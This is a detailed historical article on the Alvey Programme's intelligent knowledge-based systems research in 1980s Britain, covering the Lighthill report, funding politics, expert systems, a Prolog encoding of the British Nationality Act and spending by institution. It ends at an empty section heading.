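# The Alvey Programme's research in intelligent knowledge-based systems, 1983 to 1990

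## Why Britain funded artificial intelligence again, and why it was called IKBS

From 1983 to 1990, the British government funded research in artificial intelligence (AI) under the name intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS). The research covered programs that give specialist advice, logic programming, computer vision, natural language processing, and new hardware to run such programs. IKBS was one part of the Alvey Programme, a national information technology research scheme named after John Alvey, the British Telecom executive whose committee had proposed it.

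The whole programme had £350 million to spend over five years. The government provided £200 million and industry £150 million, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). IKBS was one of four technical areas. The others were software engineering, very large-scale integration (VLSI, packing ever more circuitry onto a chip) and the man-machine interface, which covered speech, displays and other ways for people and computers to interact. The research was meant to be "pre-competitive", that is, far enough from a product for rival firms to share it. Hansard's *HC Deb 21 January 1988 vol 125 c771W* (1988) lists three public funders: the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), which paid for university research, and the ministries responsible for defence and for trade and industry. Civil servants and staff on loan from industry and SERC ran the programme from an office called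 the Alvey Directorate.

Ten years earlier the same research council, then called the Science Research Council (SRC), had lost confidence in AI and stopped funding much of the work. Both the revival and its odd name stem from that episode.

### Lighthill's three categories

The loss of confidence followed a survey by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field. The survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), sorted AI research into three categories by the researchers' ultimate aims.

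Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading typed characters, translating or proving theorems. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers build models of the brain or mind and check them against experiments. Lighthill thought both had clear aims and a respectable record, though they had achieved less than their practitioners had hoped. Category B was the bridge between them. The letter also stood for "building robots", by which he meant any device or program that mimics a human ability without doing a useful job, such as one that plays chess or stacks coloured blocks on a table top. Researchers justified this work by what it would contribute to A and C. Lighthill argued that if this defence failed, AI was not a single subject, and A and C could be pursued and funded separately.

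He thought it did fail, mainly because of the "combinatorial explosion". The number of ways to combine the items in a store of knowledge grows far faster than the store itself. Ten facts have about a thousand possible subsets, and twenty have over a million. A general-purpose program that has to search through combinations soon runs out of time, and a faster computer barely helps. The programs that did work avoided this problem because people had written much of their own knowledge into them. His example was chess programs, which played like a decent English county club player by combining the computer's speed with a formula for scoring positions that human players had composed. Robots with cameras and hands had done worse, since they needed large amounts of computing time just to tell everyday objects apart.

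Lighthill addressed the best evidence against his view, a program by Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that conversed in English about blocks on a table top and carried out instructions to move them. He admired the program, but a large computer had been barely enough for slow conversation on a tiny subject, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to widen it. He concluded that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". Over the next 25 years, he expected A to become part of engineering and C to become part of psychology and neurobiology, while B lost its prestige and then its funding.

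AI researchers mostly rejected the scheme itself. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field in America, wrote that if one took the categories seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately" (quoted in Agar (2020), *What is science for?*). Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, held that the bridge was AI itself. His *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) defines AI as the zone where the study of computation meets the study of thinking. It offers his laboratory's robot, FREDDY, as proof that the two sides needed each other, since psychologists had been central to building it. Yet Agar found that Michie had himself drawn the field for the SRC in the mid-1960s as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, the nervous system at the other and a "bridge" marked with a query between them. Lighthill's map is so similar that Agar thinks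 Lighthill must have taken it from Michie's drawing, directly or at second hand.

Lighthill also made a positive point that matters more for the 1980s. He wrote that programs succeeded when their programmers supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, and his model case was DENDRAL, an American program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory readings. DENDRAL was an early expert system, a program that applies recorded specialist knowledge to give advice or a diagnosis. Lighthill's argument was therefore compatible with a national programme in *knowledge-based* systems, and was arguably a reason to have one.

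### Did one report end British AI?

The common account of British artificial intelligence after the Lighthill report is partly right but needs several corrections. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, part of an online archive of British computing history, describes a "massive loss of confidence" among academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Others call the period Britain's "AI winter".

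Accounts differ on who asked for Lighthill's report. *Brain boxes* (Royal Society, 2025) repeats the usual version, in which the SRC worried that British AI was not delivering the results it had promised and sought an unbiased view from an outsider. Michie objected that the council's own computing committee had already reviewed the whole subject and earmarked machine intelligence for more support, and that the council had endorsed and published that review in June 1972. By his account, Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, read the review in draft and then commissioned Lighthill personally. Lighthill's paper never went to the council for a decision, so the SRC officially remained committed to expanding the field. Lighthill's introduction supports Michie's main point. It attributes the commission to the chairman and describes the report as a "highly personal view", which the council should weigh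 alongside its official review. But the sequence was less neat than Michie's account suggests. The letters that Agar cites between Flowers and Lighthill begin in September 1971, nine months before the official review came out, and Agar also shows that the SRC gave Lighthill some direction before he began. Lighthill then spent 39 working days on the report and charged £12.60 a day.

Edinburgh, the largest target, was already in trouble. According to the Royal Society, its AI researchers had quarrelled so badly that the university considered moving one group, under the theoretical psychologist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, into its own department. James Fleck wrote in a 1982 study of the field's development that the concentration of talent, the publicity and the light teaching load had also made enemies in other departments. The hostile report therefore did more harm than it would have done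 to researchers with more allies.

The published Lighthill report does not call for any laboratory to close. It contains no costed recommendations, and Lighthill says in it that he left out all his specific comments on British research. The best-known casualty was the robot FREDDY, which lost its funding in February 1973, after the report had circulated in government departments but two months before it was published. Michie recalled that Lighthill had asked to see the robot in 1972 but did not want anyone to operate it or its project leaders to explain it. He also said that most of the people who lost their posts found new ones overseas, and that the most gifted were the most likely to go. Michie was angry, and FREDDY was his robot, but nobody seriously disputes that people left.

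Much AI research stayed in Britain. By Michie's own account, Longuet-Higgins's unit laid the foundations for Edinburgh's later department of cognitive science, and Bernard Meltzer's group, also at Edinburgh, gave rise to logic programming, in which a programmer writes logical statements and the computer runs them by proving conclusions. Sussex kept its own group and developed a programming system, POPLOG, before Alvey funding began. In a letter of November 1982 that Agar found in Lighthill's papers, Lighthill told the chairman of SERC that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", partly by sidelining Michie.

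The lowest estimate of the AI research that remained in Britain comes from Erik Arnold, a consultant who evaluated the IKBS programme. According to the summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, he thought that when the Japanese announced their plans, Britain had very few AI scientists and probably only one university department able to do the research. That is hard to accept when Edinburgh, Sussex and Imperial College were all active, unless Arnold meant one department that could cover the whole field. The evidence fits a field that had shrunk and was short of money better than one that had ended.

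Opinions differ on whether the Lighthill report deserved its influence. Lam (1990), a former civil servant, judged in *Lighthill 17 years on* that Lighthill had got "probably more things right than wrong", because AI researchers had been over-optimistic. Michie replied that this verdict is partly circular, at least for Britain, because a field that loses its funding and its best people will tend to confirm a forecast that it will not progress. His objection is fair for Britain, but it does not apply to Lighthill's forecasts about the rest of the world, where funding continued.

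### The way back, 1981 to 1983

British researchers began asking for a new programme before Japan gave them a reason ministers would listen to. During 1981 Michie and Robert Kowalski of Imperial College, a pioneer of logic programming, lobbied SERC's information engineering committee for a special programme. In August they made their case at Imperial to the committee's chairman, Laurence Clarke, an executive at the electronics firm GEC, and to John Taylor, who chaired its computing subcommittee.

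In September SERC's engineering board produced a five-year plan that cut microelectronics research by a quarter. Clarke and David Thomas, of SERC's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, decided that the best defence was to propose a much bigger, national programme that would need more money. SERC replied that extra money could come only from the body that divided the science budget among the research councils, and only for a national initiative.

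In October 1981 the Japanese government presented its Fifth Generation project in Tokyo. This was a ten-year plan, costed at roughly £700 million, to build computers that would do many operations at once, take spoken input and use artificial intelligence. Six British observers attended and came home convinced that the Japanese were serious. All six were at Cosener's House in Abingdon on 4 January 1982, when Clarke opened a four-day workshop to plan a British response.

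The workshop wanted a national initiative at once, with IKBS as its single focus, at a cost of £250 million over five years. The participants felt that Britain had already lost the contest for home electronics and standard chips, and that a new kind of computing might break the mould IBM had set. Their budget is more revealing than the slogan:

| Proposed at Abingdon | £ million |
|---|---|
| VLSI circuits and computer-aided chip design | 110 |
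| IKBS research | 30 |
| IKBS demonstrators | 30 |
| Software engineering | 30 |
| Distributed computing, networks, man-machine interface, silicon brokerage | 25 |
| Project management | 25 |

Even under the plan that put AI first, chips would have received nearly twice as much money as IKBS. AI was the plan's purpose, but much of the money was for the underlying technology. This suited a committee that had set out to rescue microelectronics, and it fits Ostler's remark in *The Alvey Programme* (1990) that the programme's origins involved more than panic over Tokyo.

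At the end of January the government and the Abingdon planners presented all this to the heads of the British computer and electronics companies, who asked for a proper inquiry and suggested John Alvey to chair it. His committee, drawn mainly from industry and government, first met in April. One member dismissed the Abingdon report as written by the wrong sort of people, meaning academics. After its first meeting, the committee had to add a professor, Roger Needham of Cambridge. Hansard's *HC Deb 12 July 1982 vol 27 c253W* (1982) records a minister's concession that Britain supported fifth-generation technology only "in a rather fragmentary way".

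Meanwhile, SERC's computing subcommittee had independently proposed long-term IKBS research in May 1982. In September the Alvey committee included a similar but larger proposal in its plan for information technology as a whole. *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) describes both. The academics thus largely wrote the content of the IKBS strand, but they lost the argument about its rank. In the Alvey report, IKBS was one of four "enabling technologies", with an estimated cost of about £26 million. (This is only roughly comparable with Abingdon's £60 million, because Alvey's large demonstrators had their own programme.) According to Ostler, John Alvey had wanted to begin from markets, but gave up after about an hour of arguing for this at the first meeting.

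The report kept a ten-year horizon for IKBS, but the programme that Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced to the Commons on 28 April 1983 was to last five years. Brian Oakley, who had attended the workshop as secretary of SERC and then directed the Alvey Programme until 1987, later insisted that the strategy had always been a ten-year one. Ostler, who was responsible for IKBS at the trade department from 1988 to 1990, found that his colleagues had completely forgotten the ten-year plan.

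### What the name meant, and who chose it

The Alvey report defined an IKBS as a "system which uses inference to apply knowledge to perform a task". Inference means drawing conclusions that nobody has stored in advance. For example, if a program holds the rule that a hot pump with a low flow probably has a blockage, and an engineer enters that the pump is hot and the flow is low, the program concludes that there is a blockage. An ordinary program could do the same, but its author would have to write the rule into a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an IKBS keeps the rule separate so that an expert can read and correct it.

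"Expert system" is a narrower term than IKBS. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, in a definition that the National Bureau of Standards (1982) adopted, required an expert system to solve problems hard enough to need "significant human expertise". The Alvey definition has no such condition, so a program that understands a spoken sentence qualifies as an IKBS even though understanding speech takes no special expertise. AI is broader than IKBS, since it includes models that only explain how people think and perform no task for a user. In practice the programme used IKBS more loosely than its definition allowed, and funded parallel computers under the same heading. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), a research service for companies that used computers, wrote that "no topic in computing is more confusing to management".

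There are three explanations for why the programme used the term IKBS rather than AI. Luke Georghiou, who worked on the official evaluation of the Alvey Programme, attributed the choice to academics who wanted to avoid the stigma Lighthill had left on the older term. Michie blamed the Alvey officials and their academic advisers from outside AI. In his view, they were so sensitive to Lighthill's legacy that they coined a new term "as a device, it may be", to fund adventurous computing without defending the "bridge" research Lighthill had criticised. Oakley wrote in a 1990 book chapter that "knowledge-based systems" came first and someone added "intelligent" to please the AI researchers. The same chapter wrongly places Lighthill's study in the 1950s, so Oakley's memory of this history may not be reliable.

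Oakley's story explains one word and could be true alongside either of the others. The dates help a little in choosing between Georghiou's account and Michie's. The Abingdon report used the full name in January 1982, before there was an Alvey committee or Directorate, so Alvey officials cannot have coined it in those roles. Later accounts also apply the name to what Michie and Kowalski asked for in 1981, though that may be hindsight. Michie's description of the advisers fits at least one person, Needham, very well. Needham went to Tokyo and Abingdon and sat on the Alvey committee, and in a 1973 comment published with Lighthill's report he had written, "I basically agree with Lighthill's conclusions". He was not hostile to the field, though, and in October 1982 he co-wrote a report urging a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Someone with those views could sincerely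 support knowledge-based systems and still see no reason to bring back the name "artificial intelligence". The new name also caused Michie a practical problem, because his speciality, machine learning, was hard to fit under it.

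## What the research themes were and how the techniques worked

The IKBS strand had five research clubs, each for people working on one theme. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, lists them:

- knowledge-based systems, including expert systems
- logic-based environments, meaning logic programming and tools for it
- declarative architectures, meaning computers designed to run logic programs and similar languages
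- speech and natural language
- vision

The strand shared the speech and vision clubs with the man-machine interface area. In one vision project, British Aerospace, GEC, Plessey and Queen Mary College spent £1.25 million on recovering three-dimensional shapes from moving pictures. The program was to measure how brightness changed between images, work out what movement of points, edges and surfaces would explain the changes, assemble these into partial objects, and compare the partial objects with stored models. Lighthill had found similar work on robot vision disappointing.

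Speech research had a more ambitious target, a word processor that would type what its user dictated. Plessey led the work, with Edinburgh, Loughborough and Imperial College. By 1986 the system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and the team wanted more than 20,000 by 1989. Plessey received £700,000 in grants but stopped work in 1987 because it could not raise the money to continue.

The other three clubs dealt with programs that reason from recorded knowledge, and with the machines to run them.

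### Expert systems

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds what specialists know about a subject, and the inference engine combines that knowledge with the facts of a case to reach conclusions. An engine with an empty knowledge base is called a shell, and people can fill it with knowledge of any subject.

The simplest way to record knowledge is as if-then rules. Solartron Instruments, Ricardo Consulting Engineers and Westland Helicopters had a £1.4 million Alvey project to monitor the condition of helicopter gearboxes. Two invented rules for such a system might be:

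- If there is metal in the oil and vibration is high, a gear is wearing.
- If a gear is wearing, ground the helicopter.

An engine can use these rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts. If sensors detect metal and high vibration, the engine adds "a gear is wearing" to the known facts. This satisfies the condition for grounding the helicopter, so the engine advises grounding it. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, such as whether to ground the helicopter. It finds a rule with that conclusion, which depends on whether a gear is wearing, and then a rule for gear wear, which depends on the metal and vibration readings. Forward chaining suits monitoring, where readings arrive all the time, while backward chaining suits consultations, because it avoids asking the user for irrelevant facts.

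Rules like these link symptoms to faults without explaining why a worn gear sheds metal, and they cannot diagnose a fault that nobody has written a rule for. The alternative is to store a model of the device's parts, how they connect, and what each does when it is working or broken. The program can calculate what readings each fault would produce and compare them with the real ones. A model takes more work to build, but it can cover combinations of faults that no expert has seen. Michie admired KARDIO, a medical system of this type. Ivan Bratko and colleagues used a computer to derive its rules for interpreting electrocardiograms from a logical model of the heart.

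### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

Extracting knowledge from specialists is slow. A team at Imperial College avoided most of this problem by choosing a subject where the knowledge was already in print, the British Nationality Act 1981. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student working without expert legal help, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into logic. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the resulting program, which ran in an extended version of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language.

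Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a British citizen or was settled in the country. Three Prolog clauses, simpler than the team's own, express this:

```
citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, D), in_force(D),
    qualifying_parent(X, D).

qualifying_parent(X, D) :- parent(P, X), citizen_on(P, D).
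qualifying_parent(X, D) :- parent(P, X), settled_on(P, D).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for values that Prolog has to find. The "or" in the Act becomes two clauses for a qualifying parent.

Now take an invented child, Nadia, born in London on 10 June 1984. Her mother, Leila, is settled in Britain but is not a citizen. The program also needs these facts, and a rule that the Act applies from 1 January 1983:

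```
born_in_uk(nadia).
born_on(nadia, 19840610).
parent(leila, nadia).
settled_on(leila, 19840610).
in_force(D) :- D >= 19830101.
```

A user enters the query `citizen(nadia)`, and Prolog chains backwards:

1. It finds the clause that concludes `citizen(X)`, sets X to Nadia, and now has four conditions to prove.
2. The facts show that Nadia was born in the UK and give her date of birth, which becomes D. That date is later than 1 January 1983, so the Act was in force.
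3. To find a qualifying parent, Prolog tries the citizenship clause, because it comes first. It identifies Leila as a parent but cannot prove that she was a citizen, so this attempt fails.
4. Prolog goes back and tries the settlement clause. It identifies Leila again, and this time a fact confirms that she was settled on the right date.
5. No conditions remain, so the answer is yes.

The programmer states only the law and the facts, and Prolog works out the steps. The Imperial team also used a shell called APES, which prompted the user for missing facts. The user could reply "why" to see the rule behind a question, or type "how" after the answer to see the proof. Where the Act was vague, the program could give a conditional answer, for example that someone was a citizen if he was of good character.

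The full translation came to about 500 rules. By December 1983, the team had about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Writing the rules took a lot of trial and error because the team repeatedly had to revise its translation of earlier sections of the Act to fit later ones. For instance, an illegitimate child can become legitimate if the parents marry, so the team had to change "is a parent of" to "is a parent of, on a certain date" in every rule that used it.

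### Why "cannot be proved" is not the same as "false"

Suppose nobody records Leila's settlement. Prolog then finds no qualifying parent and returns "no", which means only that the recorded facts do not prove Nadia is a citizen. But if another rule applies only to people who are *not* citizens, Prolog will apply it to her. This method, called negation as failure, takes "not P" to hold whenever every attempt to prove P fails. It works well when the records are complete. For example, if a full railway timetable lists no 3 a.m. train, it is safe to infer that none runs then.

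Negation as failure handled most of the negative conditions in the Act, such as exceptions to general rules. It gave the wrong answer for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. A natural translation makes the baby a citizen if it is *not* the case that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. If both uses of "not" mean failure to prove, the program reasons as follows when the parents are unknown:

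1. It cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent.
2. It therefore accepts that the baby was not born to one.
3. The exception in section 1(2) now applies, and the program does not grant citizenship.

This is the opposite of what the Act intends. The outer "not" should mean failure to prove, but the inner one should require evidence that both parents are known and that neither was a citizen or settled in Britain. In principle the program could derive this from the rest of the Act, but there were too many possibilities to write out, so Sergot and colleagues had it ask the user instead, which they conceded was "not entirely satisfactory".

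Kowalski, a member of the team, returned to the problem in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989). He suggested that programmers should declare when they had written every rule for a concept. Prolog could then use negation as failure only for such concepts. This would stop a program from treating an incomplete set of rules as complete, though it would not supply a missing fact about Leila.

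The safest reading is that Alvey paid for follow-up work on the nationality program, which already existed. Sadri translated the Act only a few months after ministers announced Alvey, and Sergot and colleagues thank SERC without mentioning Alvey. SERC was also one of Alvey's funders, so their acknowledgement does not rule out Alvey support. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, describes Alvey as a heavy funder of the Imperial approach to law, and Kowalski's later paper thanks SERC for support "as part of the Alvey Programme".

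Leith, a legal scholar and long-standing critic of logic programming, also thought the approach misunderstood law, because judges interpret legislation in a social context that a list of if-then rules leaves out. He was right about this, but Sergot and colleagues had said plainly that they were only trying to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. Leith makes a stronger case against the bigger claims for logic as a new foundation for computing. He quotes Kowalski's 2001 admission that "we failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises", including the hope that logic languages would replace conventional ones.

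### The social security demonstrator

Social security has even more rules than nationality law, and they change more often. The Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS) was therefore a natural place to try these techniques on a large scale. It joined ICL (Britain's main computer manufacturer), the software company Logica, Imperial College and the universities of Surrey and Lancaster in one of Alvey's large demonstrators, projects meant to combine several technologies in a practical application. Work began in April 1984 and was planned to last five years. The project eventually had 35 staff. Keliher puts the total cost at £7 million, half of it from Alvey.

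The demonstrator was to help claimants, the officials who assessed their claims and the civil servants who wrote the rules. Charlie Portman of ICL, who led the project, described four planned systems in ICL Technical Journal's *The ICL Fifth Generation Programme* (1987):

| System | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Policy Advice System | Help officials draft regulations and check their effects |
| Claimant Advice System | Help people find out which benefits to claim |
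| Forms Helper | Guide people through a claim form |
| Local Office System | Help staff decide whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit |

By 1987 the team had built several pilots. One looked for "traps" in the legislation, where claimants who chose the more attractive benefit at first could not move to a higher one later. Another helped officials search past cases for relevant decisions. Surrey's Forms Helper explained each box on a form, steered people away from irrelevant questions and let them go back to change an answer. Potential claimants tried it, and the researchers compared it with filling in a form on paper.

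The team also wrote an inference method that could apply the same rules forwards, from a person's circumstances to their consequences, and backwards, from a desired conclusion to the facts that would support it. Unlike ordinary Prolog, it could reach negative conclusions directly. This matters in a benefits office, which should send different letters to claimants who do not qualify and claimants who have not yet been shown to qualify.

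Some DHSS staff feared for their jobs. The department was still new to the technology. When an MP asked about its use of expert systems in July 1985, a minister replied that this was "not yet so widespread" and cited the demonstrator (Hansard, 1985). The team showed part of its work in Oxford in July 1987. Portman told *New Scientist* that he hoped people would one day check their entitlements on machines in libraries and hypermarkets.

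The team planned to rebuild and re-evaluate the four systems before the project ended in early 1989. It is unclear how far they got, or whether local offices ever used the results. In May 1990 the department was installing a central index and systems for retirement pensions and income support, as part of a £1.7 billion computerisation strategy that a minister described in Hansard (1990). The 1987 pilots are good evidence that the techniques could handle pieces of the benefits system, but not that they could run the whole system.

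### POPLOG and Flagship

Few real applications consist only of logical rules. A program to control a chemical plant also has to read instruments, do arithmetic and update a screen, and those parts are often easier to write as a sequence of steps. Sussex's POPLOG let programmers mix the two styles. Systems Designers, a software company, sold it around the world, and Alvey put more than £280,000 into two joint projects to improve it. By 1987 over 600 sites had licences, though only the improvements can be credited to Alvey.

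SD-Scicon, another software company, used POPLOG to build RESCU, a prototype expert system for controlling industrial processes. It developed RESCU for an Alvey club of firms interested in real-time expert systems. According to *Poplog applications*, RESCU ran at an ICI chemical plant and was one of the first operational systems of its kind in Europe.

Flagship was a much bigger hardware project. In a conventional program, the programmer fixes the order of the steps, which makes it hard to divide the work among many processors. A declarative program states what is true, or what a result should be, without specifying the order of the steps. In the nationality example, one processor could check whether Leila was a citizen while another checked whether she was settled.

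Flagship used a functional language called Hope, in which a program is a set of definitions for calculating results. The Flagship machine worked by graph reduction, which treats a calculation as a network of smaller ones and replaces each part with its result. To calculate (3 + 4) × (5 + 6), for example, one processor can replace 3 + 4 with 7 while another replaces 5 + 6 with 11. The multiplication then reduces to 77. Working in parallel saves little time in this example, but a large program may have thousands of parts that can be calculated at the same time.

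John Darlington and Mike Reeve of Imperial College had published a design for a parallel machine, ALICE, in 1981. Both later worked on Flagship, an ICL-led project with teams from Imperial and Manchester. Keliher also names Plessey as a partner and gives the cost as £16 million, the highest of any Alvey project. At the time, computers with several processors rarely had more than four, and these usually worked on separate jobs. The designers of parallel machines hoped to use hundreds of processors on a single job. ICL planned to attach its machine to an ordinary computer so that customers could keep their existing software and databases.

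ICL wrote PARAMEDICL, an expert system for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, to find out how much of a realistic application could run in parallel. ICL finished a prototype on a conventional workstation in December 1985. The designers wanted the system to revise its own rules based on past patients and their final diagnoses, but they ran out of time.

### Rule induction and Michie's complaint

What PARAMEDICL lacked was a form of machine learning. Michie's speciality was rule induction, in which a computer derives general rules from recorded examples of decisions. Suppose an engineer has inspected six gearboxes:

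| Case | Metal in oil | Vibration | Oil temperature | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | High | Normal | Ground |
| 2 | Yes | High | Hot | Ground |
| 3 | Yes | Normal | Hot | Fly |
| 4 | No | High | Hot | Fly |
| 5 | No | Normal | Normal | Fly |
| 6 | No | High | Normal | Fly |

A common method chooses the column that best separates the decisions. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the group with each decision. A group with only one decision scores 0, and a group split evenly between two decisions scores 1. The six cases together score 0.92. Dividing them by metal in the oil reduces the average score, weighted by group size, to 0.46. Dividing by vibration reduces it only to 0.67, and dividing by temperature leaves it at 0.92, so the program starts with metal.

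The engineer judged all three gearboxes without metal in the oil safe to fly. Among the three with metal, vibration alone accounts for the decisions. The program's rule is therefore to ground the helicopter if there is metal in the oil and vibration is high, and otherwise to let it fly. Temperature was irrelevant. Six cases are far too few to make the rule reliable, and if the engineer's decisions were wrong, the rule would repeat the mistakes.

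Michie thought that this was usually the only way to capture real expertise. He argued that only one part of the brain can put thinking into words, and that it has no access to most advanced skills. As a skill becomes automatic, people may lose the ability to describe it. His example was a typist who can type the alphabet in seconds but needs several minutes to label a diagram of a blank keyboard, often by pretending to type and noticing where the finger goes. On this view, anyone building an expert system should study what experts do before asking them what they know. Michie reported that every profitable AI company he knew of did so, including Brainware, which had built a system of more than 30,000 rules for Siemens.

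The psychological argument is persuasive, but it does not show that interviews always fail. Michie himself accepted that experts can probably explain some of their strategy for a task if each step takes more than a minute. For legislation, much of the knowledge is already written down. Induction still requires consulting experts, because somebody has to decide which columns belong in the table. If the engineer never mentions that vibration matters and nobody records it, no program can find a rule that depends on it.

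Michie also had a stake in rule induction. He was a founder of the Turing Institute in Glasgow, which did commercial work with the method and whose press published the book he cited as a full demonstration of it.

Michie also complained that machine learning did not fit easily under the IKBS label, and said that private and commercial efforts had rescued some of the work. Alvey did work with his institute, however. Under its "journeyman" scheme, company employees spent six months learning IKBS skills at either the Turing Institute or Imperial College, and 36 people from 29 organisations had done so by May 1987. In PARAMEDICL, the obstacle to learning from past cases was time, and the designers did not suggest that the subject was off limits. Neither example is a grant for machine learning research, so Michie may still have been right that the label put such work at a disadvantage. A few such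 grants would not prove him wrong either, since he said only that learning did not fit easily.

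## The money, the universities and the companies

The Alvey committee had expected IKBS to cost about £26 million. By 1987 the strand had committed roughly a third more, but nearly half of the money was for new kinds of computer.

### How big was the strand?

Totals for IKBS spending range from £32.9 million to £43.3 million. David Thomas, who directed the strand, announced the highest figure at the programme's 1986 conference. Official figures at the 1987 conference came to £34.7 million, and a confidential Alvey report that June gave £32.9 million. Keliher, who collected these figures, complained of "official coyness" about spending. The two conference totals differ mainly because Thomas included £6.3 million for infrastructure and £2.5 million for management. Without these overheads his total is £34.5 million, almost the same as the 1987 figure.

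All of these figures are probably sums promised to projects rather than money already paid. The official total was £33.9 million in April 1986 and grew by less than £1 million over the next year, which would be strange for actual spending midway through a five-year programme. One of Keliher's interviewees suggested that the strand exceeded its £26 million partly because Alvey gave it money originally meant for IKBS work in the large demonstrators.

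The 1987 conference figure breaks down like this:

| Heading | £ million |
|---|---|
| Systems architecture | 16.9 |
| Research systems | 9.6 |
| Logic programming | 3.7 |
| IKBS demonstrators | 3.1 |
| Awareness | 1.4 |
| Total | 34.7 |

By elimination, "research systems" must have covered most of the work on expert systems, language and vision. The IKBS demonstrators were smaller than the programme's large demonstrators. In one IKBS demonstrator, Shell staff worked on a program that proposed blends of oils and additives for lubricants.

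Architecture, which included Flagship, took 49% of the IKBS division's money, though Georghiou calls it "effectively a separate sub-programme". Without it, £17.8 million remains for AI in the narrower sense, or about £3.5 million a year for the whole country. Excluding all of it is slightly harsh, since the designers of these machines had logic programs and expert systems in mind. But a faster computer is not in itself AI research, and ICL also wanted to sell Flagship to ordinary customers with ordinary databases.

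Oakley estimated that AI made up nearly half of the Alvey Programme. The IKBS strand's share of the government's £200 million was much smaller, at 17%, or 9% without architecture.

Alvey also paid for AI under other headings, which explains part of the gap. The man-machine interface area spent about £14 million on speech and image processing. Four of the large demonstrators, including the social security project, were to use IKBS techniques, and their budgets add up to about £31 million. Adding all of this to the full IKBS total gives roughly £80 million, or 40% of the government's money. This count is very generous, because the demonstrator budgets include money from the companies and one of the four projects was largely about mobile phones.

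According to Keliher, microchips took almost 40% of Alvey's funds. If AI had taken nearly half, as Oakley estimated, little more than a tenth would have been left for software engineering, displays, ergonomics and networks. Oakley's figure is believable as the share of the programme that had some connection with AI, but not as the share spent on AI research.

### Who received it

IKBS had 103 projects, more than any other part of Alvey. VLSI had 82, software engineering 66 and the man-machine interface 55. Universities ran 49 of the IKBS projects without a company as a full partner, companies ran 7 on their own, and the other 47 were joint. Participants included 46 firms, 36 universities and polytechnics, and 13 other bodies, among them a cancer research institute and the Henley Centre for Forecasting. More than half of the firms took part in only one project.

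Keliher ranked the leading participants by their number of projects. The funding figures are provisional estimates from September 1987.

| University | IKBS projects | Alvey funds (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial College | 18 | 2.17 |
| Edinburgh | 14 | 1.39 |
| Sussex | 10 | 0.63 |
| Cambridge | 8 | 0.53 |
| Manchester | 6 | 1.34 |
| Strathclyde | 6 | 0.81 |

| Company | IKBS projects | Alvey funds (£ million) |
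|---|---|---|
| ICL | 10 | 4.90 |
| GEC | 8 | 1.85 |
| Logica | 6 | 0.40 |
| Systems Designers | 5 | 0.90 |
| Plessey | 4 | 2.98 |

The number of projects a university or company had is a poor guide to how much money it received. Manchester received more for its six projects than Sussex and Cambridge together received for eighteen, and Plessey received over seven times as much as Logica for fewer projects. The likely reason is the Flagship project, whose partners were ICL, Plessey, Manchester and Imperial. Without it, the money would probably have been spread much more evenly.

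Edinburgh received more grant money than any other university across the whole Alvey Programme, £5.3 million compared with Imperial's £4.7 million. Only about a quarter of Edinburgh's money was for IKBS. The rest was for microchips, software engineering and the large demonstrators, so its top ranking is weaker evidence of a recovery in its AI research than it might seem.

Alvey paid the full cost of university research but only half of a company's costs. The Alvey committee had wanted the government to pay 90% where a company agreed to share its results widely, but ministers refused. The refusal mattered more for IKBS than for microchips, because few companies had invested much in AI, while GEC, Plessey and Ferranti already had large microchip research departments. In November 1984 Oakley said he was "very worried about IKBS". He guessed that the strand had committed 40 to 50% of its money,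 called the result "very scrappy", and thought companies were doing too little research of their own.

Universities were much keener, and their grants soon outgrew the budget. SERC was originally meant to spend £50 million on university research across all of Alvey, but by 1986 its Alvey grants had reached £68.5 million. The trade and defence ministries provided £6.4 million of the difference, and SERC took £8.5 million from the unspent budgets of its other boards. Even the original £50 million came partly at the expense of other research councils. One of Keliher's interviewees said agricultural researchers had to make serious cuts to their work on new strains of raspberries. By 1985–86 SERC was spending more on information technology than on astronomy, biology, chemistry and environmental research combined.

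Several of the bigger industrial projects had obvious military uses. Solartron, Rediffusion and Smiths Industries, for example, had £2.1 million to find ways to help people operate equipment under heavy workloads and stress, with possible applications in aircraft cockpits and naval training. Yet only one of the Ministry of Defence's own research establishments joined an IKBS project.

Some small projects depended on one or two people. Cambridge and High Level Hardware, a small computer company, had about £130,000 to adapt the company's Orion computer to draw logical inferences quickly. Nine months in, the research assistant and the assistant writing the machine's low-level code both left, and the project ended.

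### Who made the decisions

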